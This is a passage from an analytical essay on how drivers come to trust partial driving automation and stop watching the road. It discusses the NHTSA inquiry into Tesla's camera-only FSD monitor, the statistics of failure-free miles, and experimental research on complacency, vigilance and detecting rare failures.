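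Bainbridge had proposed making failures obvious to address the same danger. Norman wanted the machine to give continual, informal feedback long before it failed. He also thought the automation of the time had an awkward, intermediate level of intelligence. It could take over from people in normal conditions, but it could not handle every abnormal one or keep people informed as a colleague would. He thought designers should make it either less intelligent or more intelligent.

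His argument fits some silent failures in cars better than others. A lane-keeping system could let the driver know that it is near its limits by showing that it has lost one of the two lane markings, or that it is steering harder than usual against a crosswind. But when software misses a stopped truck, it keeps running as usual and detects no problem that it could show the driver.

A car can't warn of a truck it has missed, but feedback could still help if it showed what the car had detected, because the driver might notice that the truck was missing from the display. This works only if the driver compares the display with the road in time, so Norman's remedy doesn't remove the need to monitor.

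### The inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system that Tesla offers for city streets and highways. In October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of it after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the summary that closed the preliminary evaluation, explains that FSD relies entirely on cameras to detect what is on the road ahead. When Tesla began moving away from radar in mid-2021, it introduced what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system.

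This monitor, of the kind described above, should recognize when glare, fog or airborne dust has impaired the cameras and alert the driver early enough to respond. NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility excludes ordinary rain and darkness because the car can handle them with its wipers and headlights.

On March 18, 2026, NHTSA raised the inquiry to an engineering analysis. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, this step means the agency has found enough to suggest that a problem may be real and significant. NHTSA can still close the case without finding a defect, or it can seek a recall. Its opening document for the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, with one death and one injury. The agency also planned to examine six more recent incidents.

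In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. NHTSA found more crashes in Tesla's responses where the monitor missed the problem or alerted the driver too late. In each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Two parts of the system therefore failed together, possibly for the same reason. FSD depends on the cameras to find the vehicle ahead, and if the monitor estimates visibility from the same images, glare can cause errors in both. A monitor that works well on most days may then be least reliable when the driver needs it.

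In its letter, NHTSA says the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. NHTSA also asks Tesla whether 15 public statements imply more capability than the system has. In one of them, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video that described FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Someone who believed him would have less reason to treat fog as a cue. Tesla does state in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

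The letter also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed the chime. A silent yellow alert makes false alarms less annoying, but a driver who isn't looking at the screen is more likely to miss a real warning.

Tesla's main answer on the crashes is that it has improved the monitor. It began developing an update on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. According to its own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla has also said publicly that a newer way of processing camera data, "direct photon counting", eliminates the degradation that glare causes.

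Tesla also has an argument for leaving out radar. In Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), the site's editor, a critic of Tesla, publishes part of an exchange with Musk. Musk conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made the decision. He argued that ordinary radar added more noise than useful information and would make the car less safe. This concern is reasonable if radar often reports hazards that aren't there, but radar can also reveal that glare has blinded the cameras, and a camera-only car lacks that check. Electrek adds that high-resolution radar is now widely available.

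NHTSA has asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras. Electrek thinks the document almost certainly shows that radar detects things cameras miss. That may be right, but the contents are not public, and the title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla knew.

The nine crashes are good evidence that silent failures happen on public roads, but they can't show how often. NHTSA selected them because they were crashes, so they leave out every drive on which the monitor gave a timely alert. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data kept it from identifying such crashes consistently, so some may be missing from the count. NHTSA has since asked for the monthly mileage in each mode, which it would need to calculate a rate.

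Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline for some of them. Digital Trends' timeline from October 2026 lists no outcome. In November, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD. In the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the "critical intervention rate". UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15* notes that Tesla did not disclose the absolute figures behind the claim. Even if the claim is accurate, it does not show how often the car warns the driver before the remaining failures.

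## How trust grows and attention drifts when nothing goes wrong

Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year with the system on, at an average of 50 mph, spends about 240 hours a year watching it work. A year in which nothing goes wrong is much weaker evidence that the system is safe than most people would assume.

### What a year without a failure proves

If failures happen at random at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). That chance is 5% when λ is about 3/n. At any higher rate, a driver would have had more than a 95% chance of meeting at least one failure, so a driver who has met none can exclude those rates with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

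After 12,000 clean miles, the 3/n upper limit on the failure rate is one failure every 4,000 miles. At that rate, the driver would have to recover from 124 of every 125 failures to match an unaided driver who crashes once every 500,000 miles, even if nothing else caused a crash. At 12,000 miles a year, the driver would take 125 years to collect the 1.5 million clean miles needed to show that the car fails less often than once every 500,000 miles.

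The Ford in San Antonio had covered slightly less than 12,000 miles, so even a perfect record with BlueCruise could not have ruled out a failure rate of one every 4,000 miles.

Trusting a car more after a year without a failure is still reasonable. Suppose a new owner thinks it equally likely that the car fails, on average, every 10,000 miles or every million miles. About 30% of the worse cars and 99% of the better ones would get through a year without a failure, so such a year should lower the owner's probability of having the worse car from 50% to about 23%. The owner would still have nearly one chance in four of having a car that fails a hundred times as often as the better one.

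Assuming a constant failure rate also makes clean miles seem more informative than they are. A commuter who drives the same highway every day has tested the system mainly on that highway, and a software update may make earlier miles a poor guide to later ones. Many miles don't test a particular weakness at all. If a car ignores stationary vehicles at highway speed, a driver who has never come up behind one at that speed could have 12,000 clean miles and no evidence of how the car would respond.

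Few drivers will do this arithmetic. They will remember about 500 trips of 24 miles that all ended well, and that record will feel like proof that the system is safe.

### From trust to reliance

Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) is a standard account of how such experience affects behavior. It treats trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. Reliance is what the person then does, such as leaving the system on or looking away from the road. Trust influences how much people rely on the machine, and relying on it gives them more experience of its performance, which they use to adjust their trust.

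Trust is only one influence on whether a driver relies on the system. A driver who trusts the system completely may still steer by hand because she enjoys driving, and one who doubts it may leave it on because he is tired.

Lee and See distinguish three grounds for trust: what the machine has done so far, how it works, and what its designers meant it to do. A clean record provides only the first. A driver who knew that the cruise control does not respond to stationary vehicles when the car is going faster than 65 mph would have a reason to keep watching even after years without trouble, because that knowledge is about how the system works.

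A driver's trust should match what the machine can do, so it should differ between the machine's functions and change when conditions change. If a car has held its lane for a year, the driver has reason to trust its lane-keeping, but that record doesn't show that the car will stop for a parked fire truck.

Drivers correct their trust by noticing the system's errors, but many errors are small, such as braking a little late or drifting toward the lane line, and a driver who is looking at a phone may miss them. As trust rises and monitoring falls, the driver sees less of the evidence that could lower that trust. A series of trips that seemed free of errors may include some that nobody noticed.

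*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) reports that several driving studies found a correlation between trust and monitoring, while others did not. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for recording where drivers look.

### Complacency as a matter of attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on why people miss the errors of automated systems. They explain complacency mainly by where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They pay less attention to the automated task because it seems to be going well.

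Complacency affects both beginners and experts, and Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that simple practice does not overcome it. Drivers may therefore not grow out of it. It also looks less like a character flaw, since skilled professionals are prone to it too.

Parasuraman and Manzey connect complacency with automation bias, the tendency to go along with an imperfect decision aid. This bias produces errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the aid did not prompt them, and errors of commission, in which they follow wrong advice. Not braking because the car hasn't braked resembles an error of omission, while letting the car steer into a closed lane resembles an error of commission. They found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which casts doubt on relying on the manual's instruction to keep watching the road.

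A pilot has other duties that compete with watching the autopilot, but a driver using partial automation may have nothing else to do. If complacency depends on competing tasks, a driver with an empty road and no phone might not become complacent at all. That driver could still get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch, which is called a vigilance decrement, or could look for something else to do. The competing task in a car is often one the driver has chosen.

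### Could looking away be rational?

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency. Nobody can look everywhere at once, so a sensible person checks a reliable source less often than an unreliable one. Even someone who checks at the best possible rate will miss a signal that comes and goes between checks, so a missed failure is not evidence of complacency. To show that people are complacent, researchers have to work out how often people should have checked and then show that they checked less often.

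This argument is right about the word "complacency", which is why the word here means monitoring less than the real failure rate warrants. The argument is also a reasonable defense of drivers. If a car truly fails once in a million miles, watching the road every second of every trip takes a lot of effort for very little safety.

Looking away from the road can be in a driver's own interest even when the total expected harm is greater than the benefit, as an example with invented prices shows. A driver at 70 mph wants to read a message, which takes five seconds, or about 500 feet of travel. If the system fails every 10,000 miles, the chance of a failure in those five seconds is about one in 100,000. Suppose a failure at that moment always causes a crash that costs the driver $50,000 and other people $100,000. The expected cost of reading the message is then 50 cents to the driver and $1.50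 in total. If reading it now is worth a dollar to the driver, a purely self-interested driver will read it.

A driver who checks only as often as their own risk justifies therefore checks too rarely to protect other people, such as the person in the other car who died in San Antonio.

If the system fails only once every 100,000 miles, the cost of reading the message falls to 5 cents for the driver and 15 cents for everyone combined, so reading it makes sense even for a driver who cares about everyone equally. Moray and Inagaki's objection is then correct. But the driver has to know the failure rate, and a year without a failure can't quite rule out a rate of one every 4,000 miles, at which the combined cost would be $3.75. Drivers can't easily look up the rate either, since a claim like Tesla's 25-fold improvement doesn't include it.

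Occasional checks also work much less well on a highway than in a control room. If a fault in a chemical plant takes 20 minutes to become dangerous, an operator who looks at the dial every ten minutes will see it in time, so it is reasonable to check a reliable system less often. A driver at 70 mph may have about three seconds to realize that the car isn't going to brake. Someone who glances up for an instant every ten seconds has about a 30% chance of looking during those three seconds, and then still has to understand the situation and hit the brake, so occasional glances give the driver little more protection than never looking.

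The objection also does not refute the safety argument, because a driver could check at exactly the rate Moray and Inagaki would call optimal and still hit a stopped car.

### Four weeks in a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, has followed drivers as they got used to partial automation. With the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab, it lent cars to people around Boston for four weeks and asked them to drive the cars as they would their own.

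The fullest account is *Rinse and repeat* by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024). They studied 29 drivers of two 2017 Volvo S90s with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system designed to be used with hands on the wheel. Most had never used adaptive cruise control, which controls only speed and following distance. Each had about 90 minutes of training. Cameras then recorded their trips, and analysts coded the video for what the drivers did with their hands. The analysis covers about 8,600 miles driven at more than 25 mph on highways and similar roads.

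The cars received two software updates during the project, so Reagan and colleagues split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update, group B between the two, and group C after both. The table shows the share of time drivers spent on other tasks that needed their eyes and hands, such as using a phone, adjusting the center screen, eating or grooming.

| Group and weeks | Distracted while driving manually | Distracted with Pilot Assist | Hours driven with Pilot Assist |
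|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 1.6 |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 2.4 |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.0 |
| C, weeks 3–4 | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B behaved much as the theory predicts. In the first two weeks, they were distracted less with Pilot Assist than without it, perhaps because they were cautious with a new system. In the last two weeks, distraction with Pilot Assist was more than three times as common as in the first two. Group C was distracted about a third of the time from the start and hardly changed.

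The figures for groups A and B call for caution because they come from so little driving, as the last column shows. Ten people in group B used Pilot Assist for a total of 0.6 hours in the last two weeks, so 24.7% is about nine minutes of distraction. Almost all of it was eating, grooming and similar activities, and a few long meals could account for it. Group A's figure comes from one hour of driving. Its odds of distraction roughly tripled with Pilot Assist, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a slight decrease to an 11-fold increase.

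Group C accounted for more than 80% of the driving with Pilot Assist. The trial's best-supported result is therefore that some drivers are distracted very often when using partial automation. There is weaker evidence that distraction grows over the weeks.

Group C differed from the others in several ways besides software. Its members drove more than twice as many hours. Their training emphasized the benefits of the system, while the other groups heard more about its limits. Reagan and colleagues had also changed the recruitment criteria. Any of these could explain why group C was distracted so early. In the abstract of the published version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) suggest that spending a lot of time on roads where the system works well may have sped up the change.

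If that explanation is right, trust can grow very quickly. Group C drove about 1,100 miles with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, or roughly 125 miles per driver. Even if the system never failed in those miles, each driver could have ruled out only failure rates higher than about one every 40 miles.

Drivers also took their hands off the wheel more, mostly in group A, where the share of Pilot Assist time with both hands off rose from 0.5% to 6.2%. In group C it rose from 1.5% to 2.0%, and group B almost never let go.

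IIHS later withdrew figures given in an early press article on group A. According to the correction in IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), the researchers found errors in the coding of the Volvo video and recoded all of it. The correction says that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the beginning. In the 2024 analysis, however, a ratio of 17.4 compares the odds with Pilot Assist to the odds with manual driving in the last two weeks. The odds with Pilot Assist rose by a factor of about 9.6 between the two periods, still a large change but from a very low level.

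The article also described ten drivers of a Range Rover Evoque that had adaptive cruise control but no automatic steering. They were more likely to look at or pick up a phone with cruise control on than off, and the difference grew as they got used to it. Drivers of the Volvo did not show this pattern with cruise control alone. IIHS later dropped the Evoque drivers from the analysis because it had not checked their video in the same way, so the contrast between the two cars is weak evidence. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), the corrected paper on the first Volvo group, reports that drivers using cruise control alone were about as engaged as when driving manually, or more so.

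That suggests that automatic steering makes a difference, but the finding is about how much of the driving the car does, and the trial did not compare a system that fails often with one that fails rarely. The closest it came was the 2017 update, which kept the steering active in more places where it had previously dropped out. Group B, the first to drive with the update, used Pilot Assist for a smaller share of its driving in the last two weeks than group A had, but the groups differed in too many other ways to isolate the update's effect.

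Across the groups, the odds of using some automation were about 10% lower in the second half of the trial, even though people were more familiar with the system by then. Reagan and colleagues think some people tried the system cautiously and then stopped using it. Those who kept using it may have been the ones who trusted it most, which could raise average distraction even if no individual driver changed.

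The trial also measured distraction, not whether drivers missed failures. Reagan and colleagues say it is unclear whether drivers are safer with partial automation. A car that holds its lane probably helps a driver who would have eaten at 65 mph anyway, but not necessarily one who eats because the car is holding its lane.

### Glances, workload and side tasks

A trial with 29 drivers can easily mislead, so it helps to combine many studies. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants that compared partial automation with manual driving. Nineteen took place on real roads and 22 in simulators. Because the studies used different measures, it converted each difference to a multiple of the standard deviation, which describes how much results vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2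 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Vasta and Biondi's clearest result is that drivers looked away from the road and other relevant areas more with partial automation on, by 0.51 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.73). Part of this could be harmless, because a driver supervising a system has good reason to look at the instrument panel, but glances elsewhere off the road also increased, by 0.40 standard deviations. They found no sign that journals had published only the striking results on this question, and no significant difference between real roads and simulators. Results varied a lot between studies, and a few found no change.

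The result for side tasks is weaker. Overall, drivers did slightly more of them with automation, by 0.28 standard deviations. The difference was large in the three simulator samples (0.76) but only 0.11 in the seven samples from real roads, with a confidence interval that includes zero. There were also signs of publication bias, so the overall figure may be too high.

The null result on real roads is only partly reassuring. In most of the studies of side tasks, researchers were monitoring the drivers or had restricted phone use, and people behave better when watched. An average can also hide a change over time. Vasta and Biondi count the first Volvo group as showing no overall difference in side tasks, although its drivers handled phones more with Pilot Assist in the second half of the trial. Their analysis compares driving with and without automation, but does not test whether drivers become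 less attentive as they gain experience.

A few of the studies bear on drivers' experience with automation. Vasta and Biondi cite two in which only people already familiar with partial automation did more side tasks when it was on. In another, glances away from the road grew longer over a 40-minute drive with automation but not in manual driving. In one study, by contrast, drivers did fewer side tasks when they could choose when to use the system than when researchers told them which mode to use. This is consistent with drivers choosing sensible moments to switch it on, so some experiments may exaggerate what happens on ordinary trips.

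Vasta and Biondi found no overall difference in mental workload, the share of a person's mental capacity that a task takes up. The estimated difference was 0.04 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.15. Supervising a car seems about as demanding as driving it, at least on average and in studies of this length. This counts against the simplest explanation of why attention drifts, that automation leaves drivers with too little to do.

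One suggestion is that drivers look around to ward off boredom and so keep their workload near a level they find comfortable. That would explain how glances can change while workload doesn't, but it is hard to test, because workload would look the same if supervising were just hard work. The workload measures also disagree. Drivers who had a side task in both modes rated manual driving as more demanding, while reaction-time tests suggested that partial automation was slightly more demanding. A slow reaction could mean, though, that the driver is either overloaded or barely paying attention.

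### How long a failure lowers trust

If trust grows while nothing goes wrong, a failure should lower it. A driver who survives one might watch more carefully for a long time, which would limit the danger of rare failures.

Ebinger and colleagues studied how trust changed in 40 drivers using a simulator. Their system was Level 3, so drivers could watch videos on a tablet while it was on. Each person made three highway drives of about 15 minutes. During each drive, they rated their current trust in the system eight times on a scale from 1 to 7, and eye-tracking glasses recorded where they looked.

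The first drive was sunny and uneventful. In the second, it rained heavily and the car swerved slightly toward the lane marking four times. The researchers also told participants that half their pay depended on how well they drove, though they paid everyone in full afterward. Average trust fell from 5.7 in the first drive to 3.8 in the second. The average number of manual takeovers rose from 1.3 to 3.3, and the share of time drivers spent looking at the video fell from 42% to 27%.

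The drivers noticed the danger and changed both their opinion and their behavior, which is good evidence against the idea that people trust a machine blindly. But the rain and the swerving were easy to notice. A silent failure on a clear day gives drivers no warning, and in the sunny drive they spent more than 40% of the time looking at the video.

In the third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. This happened early for half the drivers, about 4 and 9 km into a 33 km route, and late for the other half, at about 22 and 27 km. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that was not statistically significant. With only about 20 drivers in each group, late failures could have reduced trust by anywhere from 12 percentage points less to 19 points more than early ones.

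Among drivers who experienced the failures early, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it recovered fully before the end of the drive, roughly ten minutes later. These drivers watched the road more when the car failed, but by the end of the drive they were watching it no more than at the beginning.

Two swerves into another lane in 33 km are strong evidence that the system is bad. If failures came at a constant rate, a driver should expect another within about the next 16 km. Ten minutes without a swerve justify full trust only if the driver has reason to believe the cause is gone. Ebinger and colleagues see the period of low trust mainly as a loss, because drivers miss the benefits of automation, and they propose helping drivers recalibrate their trust. For a system that is still likely to fail, the quick recovery of trust seems more worrying.

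The researchers had told the drivers that each drive used a different version of the system, and nobody could be hurt. A frightening near miss on a real highway might reduce trust for months or lead someone to stop using the system. The "late" failures came only about ten minutes into a drive, and the same people had already felt the car swerve in the previous drive. A driver whose first failure comes after a year has had far longer to stop expecting one.

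## Whether rarer failures are detected less often

Drivers who look away more often might still look up in time to notice a failure. To learn whether they miss more failures, researchers have to make a system fail while someone supervises it and count the failures that person misses. Most of these experiments put students or other volunteers at a simulated cockpit, and only a few varied how often the system failed.

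The strong claim, that greater reliability can increase crashes, holds only if the share of failures people miss grows faster than failures become rarer.

### Steady and changing reliability

The best-known experiments are in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a desktop computer. In the main version, they kept a target centered with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the gauges.

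Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) describe this method more fully in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a report on 24 people. In every 10-minute block, the pointers on four gauges drifted away from the center 16 times in total. The automation usually detected the fault, turned on a red light and reset the gauge. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. These failures were silent, but they carried no risk of a crash.

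For some people, the automation always caught the same number of the 16 faults, either 14 or nine. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues expected people whose automation stayed the same to form an opinion of it early and stop checking.

The results matched the researchers' prediction. In the 1993 experiments, after about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability detected far fewer failures than people using automation whose reliability changed. In the 1992 report, the changing-reliability group caught more than 80% of failures after the fourth block, while detection in the constant-reliability group stayed low. The researchers then switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, so that people had to catch every fault themselves. The constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group.

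This is good evidence of complacency, but it provides little evidence about the effect of rarity. The automation missed either two or seven faults per block, so both groups had to deal with an average of 4.5. The groups differed in whether the number changed from block to block.

The more relevant comparison is within the constant group. Parasuraman and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference in detection between people who faced two failures per block and people who faced seven. If people miss the same share of failures at both levels, making failures 3.5 times rarer also makes missed failures 3.5 times rarer. This is only weak evidence against the strong claim. If the groups were equal in size, only six people worked at each level, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected. Automation that misses one fault in eight is also far less reliable than any car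 on sale.

The effect disappeared when the gauges were the only task. People then detected failures very well, and it made no difference whether reliability was constant or changing. This is probably because nothing else competed for their attention, and someone watching only gauges will probably notice a pointer that stays off center for ten seconds. In the version with several tasks, the researchers had told people to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel, which needed constant work, while the automation handled the gauges most of the time.

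A driver who only supervises the car is closer to the version with one task, and a driver who is also reading messages is closer to the version with several. In the Boston trial, the Volvo drivers who used the system most did other things for about a third of the time it was on, so both versions are relevant to real driving.

### One failure in half an hour

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made failures much rarer, with only one in a 30-minute session. One group did all three flight tasks, another only monitored the engine gauges, and a third did a simple visual task.

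People doing all three flight tasks were worse at noticing the automation's one failure than at noticing engine malfunctions under manual control. In that group and in the group with the simple visual task, more people caught the failure in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only monitored the engine gauges caught it equally well in both periods.

The people with the simple visual task got worse even though they had only one thing to watch. Having no competing task is therefore not enough to keep someone alert, perhaps because a plain display is harder to keep looking at than a set of engine gauges. An empty highway may be more like the plain display.

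Because each session had only one failure, the experiment can't show how the share of failures people miss changes as failures become rarer.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, varied the automation's reliability. In two studies, people flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching automated displays for failures. The researchers tested whether participants could catch a single failure over three sessions. As reliability rose, people trusted the automation more and detected fewer of its failures. They monitored poorly at realistic levels of reliability and got worse with experience.

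*The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, a dissertation by Bailey (2004), reports the experiments. People who reported more trust in the automation also monitored it less well. Display difficulty was one of the most important influences, and performance on the harder displays kept falling as people gained experience.

These results are the best direct evidence that people miss a larger share of failures when failures are rarer. They conflict with the null result from 1992, possibly because that experiment tested reliability only up to 87.5%. But people can miss fewer failures overall even when they detect a much smaller share of them. Suppose automation handles 1,000 faults. At 90% reliability it misses 100 of them, and a person who overlooks 30% of those leaves 30 uncorrected. At 99% reliability it misses ten, so even a person who overlooks all of those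 leaves only ten uncorrected.

### Tiring over a long drive

Drivers can also show a vigilance decrement, missing more hazards as a drive goes on. New Atlas' *Study shows automated cars make drivers complacent* describes an experiment led by Eric Greenlee, a psychologist at Texas Tech University. Sixty licensed drivers supervised a simulated automated car for 40 minutes. They had to spot vehicles stopped at intersections with their front ends sticking out into the lane, a hazard the automation could not detect.

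In this demanding task, a stopped vehicle emerged from fog every two or four seconds and was visible for about a third of a second. About one in 19 vehicles was dangerous, and drivers reported these by pressing a button on the steering wheel. According to New Atlas, drivers detected about 88% of them in the first ten minutes, and detection fell by 7% to 21% over the drive. Most of the decline came between the first ten minutes and the second.

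According to New Atlas, Pat DeLucia, who worked on the study with Greenlee, thinks drivers became complacent as they got used to the car doing the driving. Other results point to fatigue. The drivers had handed over their phones and had nothing to do but watch. They detected a smaller share of the dangerous vehicles when traffic appeared every two seconds than when it appeared every four, even though dangerous vehicles came twice as often at the faster rate. If drivers had missed hazards because they were rare, they should have detected a larger share at the faster rate.

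The simulated car traveled at 60 mph, so its drivers met a hazard about once a mile. If a car failed every 10,000 miles, a driver averaging 50 mph would meet a failure about every 200 hours. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about drivers who no longer expect a failure. But it does show that people can get worse at supervising a car within half an hour, even when they know it will fail and are watching for failures. Software updates that make the car more reliable would not obviously prevent this.

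### How rarity changes a careful person's judgment

When failures are rare, drivers can miss a larger share of them, even if they are fully awake and never look away. Signs of failure are often ambiguous. A car that has not started braking for a queue may have failed to detect it, or may be about to brake a little late. If failures are common, it makes sense to take over at the slightest doubt, but if nearly every doubtful moment turns out to be harmless, a sensible driver waits for stronger evidence and so sometimes takes over too late.

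Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions under uncertainty, can estimate how large this effect might be. Suppose the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve in harmless moments and another during real failures, with averages two standard deviations apart. Suppose also that missing a failure is 100 times as harmful as taking over needlessly. The table shows the results for a driver who knows how common failures are and always takes over when the evidence passes the cutoff that minimizes expected harm.

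| Share of doubtful moments that are failures | Failures missed | Needless takeovers, as a share of harmless moments | Failures missed per 10,000 doubtful moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1.4% | 58% | 14 |
| 1 in 100 | 16% | 16% | 16 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 56% | 1.6% | 5.6 |

From the top row to the middle row, failures become ten times rarer, but the share the driver misses grows more than elevenfold, so total misses rise slightly. From the middle row to the bottom row, the share missed grows less than fourfold, and total misses fall by almost two-thirds. The strong claim is therefore possible even for a driver who does everything right, but here it holds only where the driver starts out missing very few failures. To miss so few, the driver in the top row has to take over at more than half of the harmless moments, which few people would tolerate.

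Experience with a reliable machine seems to make people slower to conclude that something is wrong. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which 60 people used an automated aid to inspect smartphone screens for scratches. The aid was right 75% or 90% of the time during training. Over the next 100 screens, its reliability either stayed the same or dropped by five or ten percentage points without announcement, and people pressed a button if they thought it had dropped.

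After 100 screens, people trained at 75% reliability had a 50% chance of reporting a drop of 2.5 points. For people trained at 90%, the drop had to reach 4.6 points for the same chance. Tan and colleagues think a good early record led people to dismiss the first errors as random.

That may be so, but people trained with the 90% reliable aid were also much less likely to report a decline that had not happened. In the fitted model, a typical person trained at 75% has a 31% chance of making a false report within 100 screens, compared with 9% for one trained at 90%. When reliability does drop by ten points, the chances of a report are 91% and 94% respectively. The more reliable aid made people more cautious about reporting a problem, but it did not stop them from noticing a large one. The experiment also tested whether people recognize a pattern over many errors, while a driver approaching a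 stopped truck has to react to a single one.

### The first failure and the next one

The clearest evidence about a first failure on the road comes from a study of a warning system. In *What if it Suddenly Fails?*, Mahr, Cao and colleagues (2010) had 32 people drive a simulated two-lane highway at 120 km/h, with no other traffic, and brake or change lanes to avoid obstacles. At first they had no help. Then, for most of the experiment, the car warned them of every obstacle before they could see it, with occasional false alarms. At the end, it failed to warn them of two obstacles, each of which became visible 70 meters ahead, or about two seconds away.

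Drivers handled 19.1% of the obstacles wrongly or too late without assistance, but only 1.4% with warnings. At the first unwarned obstacle, 84.4% of the drivers failed, and most did not react at all. At the next one, all 32 drivers tried to change lanes, but 56.3% failed.

The second obstacle was harder than the first. Without assistance, drivers had made errors 7.0% of the time at the first, which always required braking, and 31.3% of the time at the second, which required a lane change. Compared with unassisted driving, the first failure made errors about 12 times as common, while the second nearly doubled them. Drivers seem to have become much more careful after a single failure.

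When an experiment exposes each person to many failures and reports the average result, most of that average comes from failures after the first. A driver whose car fails once in ten years has probably stopped expecting a failure by the time each one happens, so the result for the first failure may be a better guide to that driver than the average.

By Mahr and colleagues' own figures, a system that warned of 99% of obstacles would be safer than one that warned of 75%, even though its drivers would be far worse at coping with its failures. Mahr and colleagues conclude instead that a 75% reliable system would be best for use on the road, because drivers would remain alert. If a system warned of 75% of obstacles and drivers handled the rest as well as they did with no assistance, they would fail at about 5.8% of all obstacles. If a system warned of 99% and drivers failed at 84.4% of the rest,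 they would fail at about 2.2% of all obstacles.

The comparison is limited because a warning system leaves steering and braking to the driver, who therefore has to watch the road at least some of the time. The experiment was also much shorter than the time it takes to get used to a new car, so its drivers may have been less complacent than an owner would be.

### The lumberjack dispute

Researchers have done much more work on a related topic, the effect of letting a machine do more of a job. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the machine works, but worsens performance when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

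A higher degree of automation is different from greater reliability, so evidence about one can't show what the other would do to the driver.

The main evidence for the lumberjack effect is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of the four members of Wickens' group had worked on. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the machine by how much they did and calculated the correlation between that ranking and people's performance. A correlation of 1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means that it always went with worse. The average was 0.51 for routine work (16 experiments) and −0.34 for performance after a breakdown (nine experiments).

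The drop in performance after a breakdown seemed largest when a machine went from analyzing information to choosing what to do. Partial driving automation is in the riskier group because it chooses and carries out steering and braking. The method used only rankings and treated any difference that was not statistically significant as a tie, so it can show that people tend to do worse after a more automated system breaks down, but not how much worse.

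Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that such results apply to skilled work. They point out that only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The results of the four showed no consistent pattern. Only one, a study of air traffic controllers, measured recovery from a breakdown, and it found that the degree of automation had no effect.

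Jamieson and Skraaning add early results from their own work with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. More automation did not affect the operators' performance or workload, and improved their awareness of the situation. They argue that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, so more laboratory data on simple tasks will not help designers of power plants.

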